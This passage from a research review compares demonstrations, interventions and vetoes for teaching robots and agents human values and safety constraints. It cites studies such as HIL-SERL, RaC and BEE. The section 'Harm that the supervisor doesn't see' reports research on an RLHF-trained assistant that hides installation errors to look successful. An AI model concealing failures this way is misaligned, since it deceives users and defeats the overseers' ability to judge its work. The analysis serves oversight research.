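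### Where "good enough" ends

Even a faultless human's choice to stop or permit an action in this game reveals only whether U is negative. Suppose two people stop a car whenever its gap to parked vehicles falls below half a metre. One would prefer a gap of one metre and the other two metres, but if they only ever stop the car, their records are identical. Stops mark the edge of what Spencer and colleagues call the "good enough" region but don't rank the behaviour inside it. For the same reason, Pronovost and colleagues' minimal-intervention face can contain both good and bad policies.

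One reply is that people are inconsistent near the limit, and their inconsistency is informative. Suppose a supervisor stops the car 90% of the time at a gap of 40 cm, 50% at 60 cm and 10% at 80 cm. With β = 1, Jeon and colleagues' formula implies that at 40 cm, letting the car continue is worth 2.2 points less than stopping it. At 60 cm the two are worth the same, and at 80 cm continuing is worth 2.2 points more. The frequencies provide a scale of value and not just a boundary. But the scale ends at the gap where she no longer stops the car, so it can't compare one metre with two. It also assumes that she is inconsistent because the options are close in value. If she was distracted half the time, the formula would treat her distraction as a mild preference.

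Corrections answer the objection better, because a driver who takes the wheel also shows where she would rather the car be, although she may stop correcting well before it gets there. A demonstration shows the position she likes best but not how she ranks the others, so the objection counts against inferring a full set of values from either interventions or demonstrations. It matters less for inferring a safety constraint, because the constraint is itself a boundary.

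### Different rewards behind the same choices

More feedback can't always settle which reward function is right, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which reward functions would remain possible after unlimited data of a given kind.

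Potential shaping produces many such pairs. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 5 in row 2 of the floor and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The robot then gains 5 points when it enters row 2 and loses 5 when it leaves, so every route from A1 to D1 keeps its original total. The owner's choices among these routes therefore can't reveal whether she values being in row 2.

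This ambiguity is harmless on the floor because the same routes are best under both reward functions. According to Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity matters only if the remaining reward functions lead to different results in the intended use. By this test, most kinds of data are good enough to find the best policy in the environment where people gave the feedback.

A change of environment can make the ambiguity dangerous. Suppose that when the robot tries to move onto a safe tile, it slips onto a dangerous one 10% of the time. The true reward is 0 for the safe tile and −10 for the dangerous one, so the average reward for the move is −1. A reward function that gives −1 for both tiles has the same average. If the owner's decisions depend only on averages, they fit both reward functions equally well. If worn tyres then make the robot slip 50% of the time, the true average falls to −5, but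 the wrong reward function still gives −1. A robot that learned the wrong function would underestimate the danger by a factor of five.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version of this result. If the data depend only on the expected value of each action, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment behaves differently. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state the robot actually reaches, as they do in the slipping example.

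Demonstrations are vulnerable to this problem, and those of a perfectly optimal demonstrator are among the most ambiguous data that Skalse and colleagues studied. They did not analyse vetoes, but a supervisor who decides by comparing expected values, as in MILE's takeover formula, produces data of the kind their proof covers. Comparisons of recorded outcomes are less vulnerable. A person shown a recording of a slip and one of a safe move can say which she prefers, and her answers over many such pairs reveal the difference that is lost in averages.

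Skalse and colleagues propose reducing the ambiguity by combining kinds of data that leave different questions open. The benefit is limited in a single environment, because most kinds of data leave similar questions open. Collecting data in several environments is more promising, and it is why the owner's second errand could settle whether B1 was forbidden.

### Values and mistakes

The ambiguity is much worse if the learner doesn't know how rational the person is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Someone who watches her sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

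For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. If the owner always stops the robot before it enters B1, at least three explanations fit:

- She wants the robot to stay off B1 and acts sensibly.
- She wants the robot to enter B1 and always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular and stops the robot by reflex.

Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does next.

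When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they show that this preference doesn't single out the sensible one. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so they are about equally simple. The third is probably simpler than any realistic account of a person. A realistic planner would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay for chocolate and why it shifts the price of wine less.

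Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they err, which observation alone can't supply. People routinely judge when others are acting irrationally, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Jeon and colleagues' formula makes one such assumption, that the better an option is for a person, the more likely she is to choose it. This rules out the perverse owner, but it also treats every mistake as random, and many human mistakes are systematic.

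The same problem arises with demonstrations. *Data for IRL*, a forum post on the data needed to learn human values, gives the example of a person who takes a long route because she doesn't know about a shortcut. A learner that assumes she knew about the shortcut may conclude that she likes something along the long route. In another example, a risk-averse person picks the safer of two options, even though the riskier one is worth more on average by her own values. The learner concludes that she values the safer option more highly.

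Interventions add a second kind of judgment. A driver who habitually speeds may still stop a learner that does the same. The conflict suggests that at least one of these behaviours doesn't reflect what she wants, but it doesn't show which. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her driving and her vetoes together, since both are behaviour.

Another response is to change how people give feedback so that it fits the learner's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where people compared pairs of short driving sequences in a game. Some learning algorithms assume people prefer the sequence that earned more reward, while others assume they prefer the one with better decisions. These assumptions can predict different preferences, for instance when a car collects coins but wastes time getting to its goal.

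Training people to judge by one of these standards made their answers fit it closely. Rewording the question alone also helped, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. Participants trained on one of the two standards failed to follow it in a new game, possibly because of fatigue. The same approach might work for vetoes, by teaching a supervisor to stop a robot exactly when continuing would be worse than standing still, as Jeon and colleagues' formula assumes. But if people find a rule tiring in a short experiment, they may not keep following it through a long shift of supervision.

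### Harm that the supervisor doesn't see

A supervisor vetoes actions that look harmful to her, but an AI system may be able to change how its actions look. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of trajectories and a system learns a reward function from their answers. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If the log contains no error, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failure.

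Lang and colleagues replace the true reward in the usual formula for comparisons with the reward the person expects, given what she saw. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6, because the user also loses the error message. When the person sees a clean log, she thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing happened, worth 0, and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The clean log is therefore worth −1.2 to her. With β = 1, she prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 98% of the time. If she could see everything, she would prefer it only 27% of the time.

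They prove that, if what people see depends only on the true state and not on chance, a system trained on such comparisons either finds a truly optimal policy or goes wrong in at least one of two ways. It may make its results look better than they are, which they call deceptive inflation, or accept worse actual results to make a better impression, which they call overjustification. The theorem is about comparisons, but a supervisor with the same beliefs would make the same mistake with a veto. If she stopped anything she valued below −3, she would stop the visible failure and allow the hidden one.

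The proposed remedy is to model what the person believed when she gave the feedback. If the learner knows those beliefs exactly, the person's feedback sometimes determines the value of every trajectory, up to a constant. In other cases, no amount of feedback can remove the ambiguity. Modelling the beliefs improved performance in small proof-of-concept experiments. But the learner needs to know what the person would infer from a clean log, and she may not know that herself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the problem of limited observation to the decision to switch a machine off.

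Demonstrators also do harm they don't notice. A person who wheels a trolley through wet paint without seeing it leaves a record that makes the route look acceptable. The problem is worse with interventions. A demonstration contains only the harms the demonstrator happens to cause, but a learner trained to avoid vetoes can find new harms that are hard to see, much as the *Road Runner* learner found gaps in its Blocker.

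### Reasons outside the learner's hypotheses

So far, the true reward has been among those the learner considers. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) study the case where it isn't in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. For example, a person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's model of her preferences doesn't include distance to the table, so it attributes the push to something else.

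For example, suppose the robot considers only two reasons for a push. If she wants the cup away from a laptop, pushing left has a penalty of 0, pushing down has a penalty of 0.5 because it helps a little, and pushing right or up has a penalty of 1. If she wants the cup further from herself, pushing right has a penalty of 0 and every other push has a penalty of 1. The robot's model treats pushes with lower penalties as more likely, with β fixed at 3, and initially gives the two reasons equal probability. After she pushes down three times, the robot assigns 98% probability to the laptop reason, even though neither reason is right.

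The usual formula asks only which hypothesis fits best. Bobu and colleagues' method also asks whether any of them fits well. It treats β as unknown and updates the robot's belief in the reason θ and in β together:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(push | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

If β is zero, the robot's model treats her pushes as random. A low estimate of β therefore means the robot can't explain her pushes, and Bobu and colleagues call the estimate "situational confidence". In the example, suppose the robot initially considers β equally likely to be 0 or 3. After three pushes down, it gives an 86% probability to β = 0 and only 57% to the laptop. It could then ask her what she wants instead of acting on the wrong reason.

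The method worked with both demonstrations and corrections, so this objection applies to both. *Data for IRL* gives a version for demonstrations, in which a person fetches a key from one corner and opens a chest in another. If the data don't record whether she has the key, the learner may conclude that something along her route was rewarding.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge limits to situational confidence, which they tested only on motion-planning tasks with a few possible preferences. The more hypotheses a learner has, the more likely it is that a wrong one will explain the feedback fairly well, and the learner may then mistake ignorance for slight human error. Only more varied feedback would reveal the problem. Bare vetoes make it harder to detect, because a stop fits some explanations that a push down at the same moment would contradict. If the owner stops the robot because the cat is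 asleep on B1, a robot that knows about tiles but not cats can easily explain the stop by concluding that B1 is forbidden.

### Two studies of correction timing

Researchers have tested with real people whether the timing of a person's intervention helps a learner work out what that person wants. Both main tests used recordings of the 120 people in the block-fitting study. In the first, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, timing improved early guesses of a person's goal but not estimates based on where the person let go of the arm.

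In that study, Wang and colleagues divided the area around the board, 40 by 60 cm, into a grid with points one centimetre apart and asked how likely each point was to be the person's goal. For comparison, they estimated where a block would actually fall into the hole, using 100,000 simulated drops for each shape. Their combined model multiplied the evidence from timing and position as

P(goal | timing, position) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 · P(position | goal)^0.2

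The exponents control how much each kind of evidence counts, and these values worked best in a preliminary test. Once the data included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, even the early guesses were worse with timing added than with position alone.

Most of the corrections came late. The second study, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), kept only those from the first 90% of the movement, which left 876 of the 3,585, or about a quarter. The benefit of timing in the first study was therefore limited to a minority of corrections.

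Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into a set of preferences and trained a value function V to agree with them. The probability that a person prefers state a to state b is Φ((V(a) − V(b))/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise. They built preferences from the motion after the intervention in two ways, and from the motion before it in two others. They then tested whether V could identify the goal and forecast how soon the person would step in. In the trials used to choose the settings, the average errors were:

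| Assumed preference | Error in identifying the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected path as a whole is better than the planned one | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| The corrected path is better than the planned one at each of 30 points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| The robot's motion gets steadily worse until the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| The motion improves to a peak, then gets worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

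The learner identified the goal best from the correction and forecast the intervention best from the motion before it. A model that combined the second and third rows did well at both, but it was not significantly better at identifying the goal than the point-by-point comparison alone. As in the first study, timing added little once the learner had the whole correction.

The form of the value function mattered more than the choice of preferences. When V was a weighted sum of the motion's features, as many methods of learning from feedback assume, the errors in identifying the goal rose to between 1.6 and 2.9.

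The combined model performed about as well on people whose corrections it had not trained on, which suggests it learned more than individual habits. Shuffling the order of the values before an intervention made the model's forecasts worse, so it was using how the motion developed over time. This casts some doubt on EIL's assumption that nearly all steps without an intervention are equally acceptable, since people may become steadily less satisfied before they act.

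But the value functions learned from more than the corrections, because Wang and Fitzgerald also adjusted them during training to point to the true goal. The researchers knew that goal, but nobody could supply it in a home or on a road. The forecasts also used the true goal, and the study did not test whether a robot guided by the learned values would need fewer corrections. Both studies used the same people and the same task, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

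The researchers chose each goal, which was a position on the flat board. They told participants which hole each block belonged in and promised a bonus for successful attempts, so everyone had the same aim. Participants didn't have to weigh one aim against another, and no helpful movement was forbidden. The studies show that a learner can use corrections to locate a target that people are already trying to reach. They did not test whether corrections reveal why a person cares about a target or what she would refuse to do to reach it.

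## Demonstrations and interventions compared at equal human effort

Demonstrations and interventions both take a person's time, so a fair comparison gives each method the same amount. Researchers measure that time in different ways, and the choice of measure can determine which method looks better.

Suppose one person demonstrates a task for 20 minutes, and the resulting policy succeeds 70% of the time. Another person supervises a robot for 60 minutes, steers it for 6 of them, and gets an equally good policy. The interventions took less than a third of the effort if effort is measured in minutes of human control, but three times as much if it is measured in minutes of attention, because the supervisor also had to watch the robot for the other 54 minutes.

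One compromise is to count a minute of watching as a fraction w of a minute of steering. The supervisor's effort is then 6 + 54w, which is less than the demonstrator's 20 only if w is below about 0.26. If she can watch three robots at once, her watching time per robot falls to 18 minutes and the threshold rises to about 0.78, although she may then miss more mistakes.

Published comparisons use both extremes of w, the weight given to a step the expert only watches. When Cai and colleagues tested their AIM gate, they counted every step the expert watched in human-gated methods, which sets w to 1. A study that counts only the steps in which a person acts sets w to 0. Other studies fix the number of episodes, so a supervised run counts the same as a demonstration however little the supervisor does. Whatever the unit, a fair comparison also has to count the demonstrations that most intervention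 methods start from.

Some experiments aren't designed to equalise human effort. *PathTime-VLA* (2026) trained robot policies on 30 demonstrations per task, then used DAgger to expand the data to 60 trajectories. If the second policy does better, the cause could be the corrections or simply the extra data. Training a third policy on 60 demonstrations would help separate the two explanations. The paper mainly compared ways for a policy to represent its actions, and it kept the data the same for that comparison.

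### Landing a simulated drone

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) compared demonstrations, interventions, and both in sequence. Four people taught a simulated four-rotor drone to land on a small platform on top of a vehicle. A landing counted as a success if the drone came down within half a metre of the platform's centre.

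Each person taught the drone in three ways, starting from an untrained neural network each time. They gave only demonstrations, only interventions, or demonstrations for the first half of the episodes and interventions for the second. They used each method with totals of 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes, and the researchers tested each resulting policy on 100 landings. All three methods used supervised learning to copy the human's actions.

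| Training | Success after 8 episodes | Success after 20 episodes | Human-controlled steps in 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 54% | 76% | About 2,530 |
| Demonstrations, then interventions | 75% | 90% | About 1,570 |

Interventions alone did worst at 8, 12 and 20 episodes, although they required slightly fewer human-controlled steps than the combination. The averages are uncertain because there were only four participants. The standard errors were about 9 percentage points after 8 episodes and 3 to 6 after 20.

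Goecks and colleagues compared the conditions at an equal number of episodes, although they describe this as equal human interaction time. At 10.5 actions per second, the 20 demonstrations took about four minutes, or 12 seconds each. In the combined training, the person controlled the drone for two and a half minutes but also had to watch it fly itself. Each of the ten supervised flights could last up to 48 seconds. If they all did, the combined training would have taken about ten minutes of attention, enough time for 50 demonstrations.

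Even on this least favourable assumption, the combination roughly tied with demonstrations for the same amount of human attention. After 8 episodes its success rate was 75%, about the same as after 20 demonstrations. Four demonstrations and four supervised flights of maximum length would take about four minutes, as long as the 20 demonstrations took. If the supervised flights were shorter, the combination was ahead.

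### HIL-SERL

On real robots, some of the strongest results come from combining human corrections with reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present a system called HIL-SERL, whose lead author also led the work on RLIF. Training has three stages:

1. A person steers the robot through successes and failures for about five minutes. A classifier learns from the images to recognise when the task is complete, and its output becomes the reward.
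2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises by reinforcement learning while the person watches and takes over when necessary. Half of each training batch comes from the human's demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's recent experience, which also includes the corrections.

On tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard, the robot reached a 100% success rate, usually within one to two and a half hours. For most tasks, Luo and colleagues also trained a policy with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. HG-DAgger succeeded an average of 54% of the time across the ten individual tasks they compared. Because both methods received similar human help, the gap mainly shows the value of adding a reward and practice, and doesn't show that corrections are better than demonstrations.

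A second set of tests, on three tasks, is closer to that question:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning without human help | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections made a large difference on the first two tasks, even though the alternative used up to ten times as many demonstrations. They were unnecessary on the third task, which involved a fast movement during which Luo and colleagues say human intervention is difficult and undesirable.

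The 200 demonstrations may still have taken less of a person's time. If each lasted about ten seconds, as the researchers assume elsewhere, they add up to 33 minutes, not counting resets, whereas HIL-SERL's training on the memory card took an hour and a half. A test that gave both methods equal human attention might therefore allow 500 demonstrations. The extra demonstrations might not have helped cloning much, since its success rate at flipping was 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

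How the person intervenes also matters. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly making long takeovers that finish the task, because the learner then overestimates the value of the states before each takeover. Results may also depend on how much the learner practices, since HIL, which failed to learn in Teegavarapu and colleagues' tests with people, is based on Luo and colleagues' system.

### Recovering before correcting

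*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon, makes a more direct comparison with demonstrations. The method begins with demonstrations, then lets the robot act while a person watches. When the robot seems about to fail, the person first moves it back to a familiar position and then completes the current part of the task. The episode ends there, so the robot doesn't practise later parts from a position that the person helped it reach. The robot still learns by copying actions.

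Ordinary robot data contain few such recoveries. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.7% of those episodes. In their simulated task, people who intervened without the new rule recorded three to ten times as many frames of correction as of recovery. With the rule, people recorded at most twice as many.

The researchers gave each method the same budget of human-collected frames. They could collect the large set of extra demonstrations on a real robot for only one task, in which two arms put a shirt on a hanger and hang it on a rack. HG-DAgger did better than full demonstrations, and RaC did better than both. RaC matched the performance of full demonstrations with at most half as much human data.

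RaC succeeded 78% of the time with five hours of data. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and policies, so the comparison Hu and colleagues ran in their own laboratory is better evidence of how the kind of data affects success.

But the budget leaves out some of the supervisor's time. When the robot completes a run without help, RaC adds the run to the training data without counting any human time, even though somebody had to be ready to intervene. This uncounted time grows as the robot improves. At a success rate of 78%, the supervisor watches between three and four successful runs for every failure. If the uncounted time equaled the counted time, a twofold advantage over demonstrations would disappear. Canceling the advantage over the earlier system would take about 84 hours of uncounted time.

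### Practice, corrections and large robot models

Newer systems often start from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. The company Physical Intelligence trained one on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then improved it through practice. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called RECAP.

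In RECAP, the model first learns each new task from demonstrations. It then attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with a person who can take over. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. RECAP uses these estimates to label each of the robot's actions as better or worse than a threshold for the task, and trains the model on both kinds with the label as an input. When the robot works, the software sets the label to "better". RECAP always labels human corrections "better" too, which assumes that the operator acts well.

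The final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the model trained on task demonstrations when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and it failed about half as often. These gains came from practice and corrections together, and no test measured the effect of the corrections alone. For box assembly, each of the two rounds combined 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included interventions. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 autonomous attempts per round with no corrections, and after two rounds they completed 50% more tasks per hour.

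Amin and colleagues argue that corrections are good for fixing large mistakes but can't perfect a skill. Taking over disrupts the robot's movement, even experts correct inconsistently, and an operator can't easily make the robot slightly faster. The autonomous attempts took human effort too, since people had to judge the results and reset the scene.

Corrections can make a good policy worse. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of improving a VLA model, allowing each the same number of robot episodes. After training on demonstrations, the model succeeded at plugging in a phone charger 90% of the time. After further training with RLT, a method that stores corrections in place of the model's own proposals, its success rate fell to 58%. RLT reached 97% only with about three times as much practice.

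BEE instead learns how people usually change each proposed movement and how consistent those changes are. Their corrections varied about three times as much for some of the arm's joints as for others. The policy stays close to the human's corrections where they are consistent and can deviate more where they vary. It reached 100% with the charger, and its average over four tasks was 91%, compared with 58% for RLT and 39% for the original model. People also controlled the robot for less of the training, 31% of steps compared with 49%. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test what the same human effort would have achieved if spent on more demonstrations.

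### Why demonstrations usually come first

People usually give demonstrations until the learner can roughly do the task, then supervise it. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five real-robot tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, then adds corrections while the robot practises.

Without demonstrations, an untrained learner rarely gets far enough to make informative mistakes. The drone's supervisor would have to take over almost at once and do much of the flying, so the interventions would amount to a series of short demonstrations. Goecks and colleagues attribute the poor results of training on interventions alone to the learner's random early behaviour. An untrained robot may also do more damage before the supervisor can react.

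Without interventions, covariate shift remains a problem, because extra demonstrations mostly repeat what the learner already does well. An expert's time is therefore more useful later in training, when each takeover corrects a mistake that the current policy makes.

The evidence for starting with demonstrations is weaker than the practice suggests. Luo and colleagues tested their system with only demonstrations and with neither demonstrations nor corrections, but not with only corrections. Goecks and colleagues tried only an even split between demonstrations and interventions, and suggest that a better switching point may exist. Some methods also work without demonstrations. Peng and colleagues' PVP learned to drive in simulation from interventions alone and far outperformed behavioral cloning. Its supervisors were present for only a third more steps than the cloning demonstrators, so extra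 attention is unlikely to explain the difference.

The usual order, demonstrations first and interventions second, has another drawback for teaching safety constraints. A learner that starts with good demonstrations commits few violations for its supervisor to veto, like the well-trained *Pong* player in Saunders and colleagues' experiment. If the period of supervision is also short, the result could be a capable robot with almost no direct evidence about what is forbidden. Planted mistakes or deliberately chosen starting positions could provide some of that evidence sooner.

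### Task success and safety violations

None of the main measures in these studies counts safety violations separately:

| Study | What it held equal | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Goecks and colleagues | Number of episodes | Successful landings, human-controlled steps |
| Luo and colleagues | Episodes and interventions, against HG-DAgger | Success, time per task, intervention rate |
| Hu and colleagues | Human-collected frames | Success, share of the task completed |
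| Amin and colleagues | No equal-effort comparison with extra demonstrations | Success, tasks completed per hour |
| Zhao and colleagues | Robot episodes | Success, intervention rate |

Some failures involve harm, but others don't. An espresso attempt, for instance, fails if the robot spills the coffee or takes longer than 200 seconds, so halving the failure rate could leave the number of spills unchanged. In HIL-SERL, a hand-designed controller limited the robot's movements during practice, so any lack of damage isn't evidence that the policy learned a safety constraint.

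RaC shows how a robot can succeed more often and yet be less safe. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot can return to a familiar position and retry, for up to three attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, its success rate rises to 94%. But if each attempt also has a 2% chance of breaking something, the average number of breakages per task rises by more than half, because the robot now makes an average of 1.56 attempts instead of one. Retrying therefore suits tasks in which mistakes can be undone.

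Interventions also reduced crashes in some of the earlier driving experiments. PVP crashed less than half as often as cloning, though this improvement was much smaller than the one in success rate. On Spencer and colleagues' model car, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after a third as much driving as the cloning demonstrations took, while the cloned policy never stopped colliding.

A complete comparison would count constraint violations both during and after training. During a demonstration, only the demonstrator acts, so the learner can't violate a constraint. When the learner acts under supervision, it may violate one before the supervisor reacts. Interventions could therefore produce a safer final policy but make training more dangerous, and the better choice depends on whether training takes place in a simulator or on a public road.

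Equal effort can also mean giving the learner the same number of chances to learn the constraint. On the four-by-four floor, the owner's first walk gave the robot 0.58 bits of information per move about which tiles were forbidden, compared with 0.81 bits for each supervised attempt to enter an unknown tile. Interventions are more informative by this measure only if the learner goes where the constraint is still uncertain, and a robot practising to succeed at its task has little reason to do that.

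### Edits and rejections of an agent's work

The same accounting applies to language-model agents. A programmer who writes a code change herself produces a demonstration. If an agent writes the change and she fixes it, her edit is a correction, and if she rejects it without explanation, she gives only a veto.

Suppose a programmer needs ten minutes to write a change and three minutes to read one by an AI agent, and she rejects one in ten. She then spends 30 minutes reading for each rejection, enough time to write three changes herself. A count of rejections or edited lines would miss nearly all of this effort. But if she would have read the agent's changes anyway for her own work, collecting her decisions as training data takes almost no extra effort, so the equal-effort comparison matters mainly for people paid to produce training data.

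Her edits may also reflect the habits of one project, such as how it names its files. A fair test of what the agent learned would use other projects and other people, and would count forbidden actions separately from the share of changes users accept. Most of the robot experiments have a similar limitation, because they train and test a policy on the same task. Amin and colleagues report that their robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, but folding new clothes requires less generalization than obeying an old constraint during a new task.
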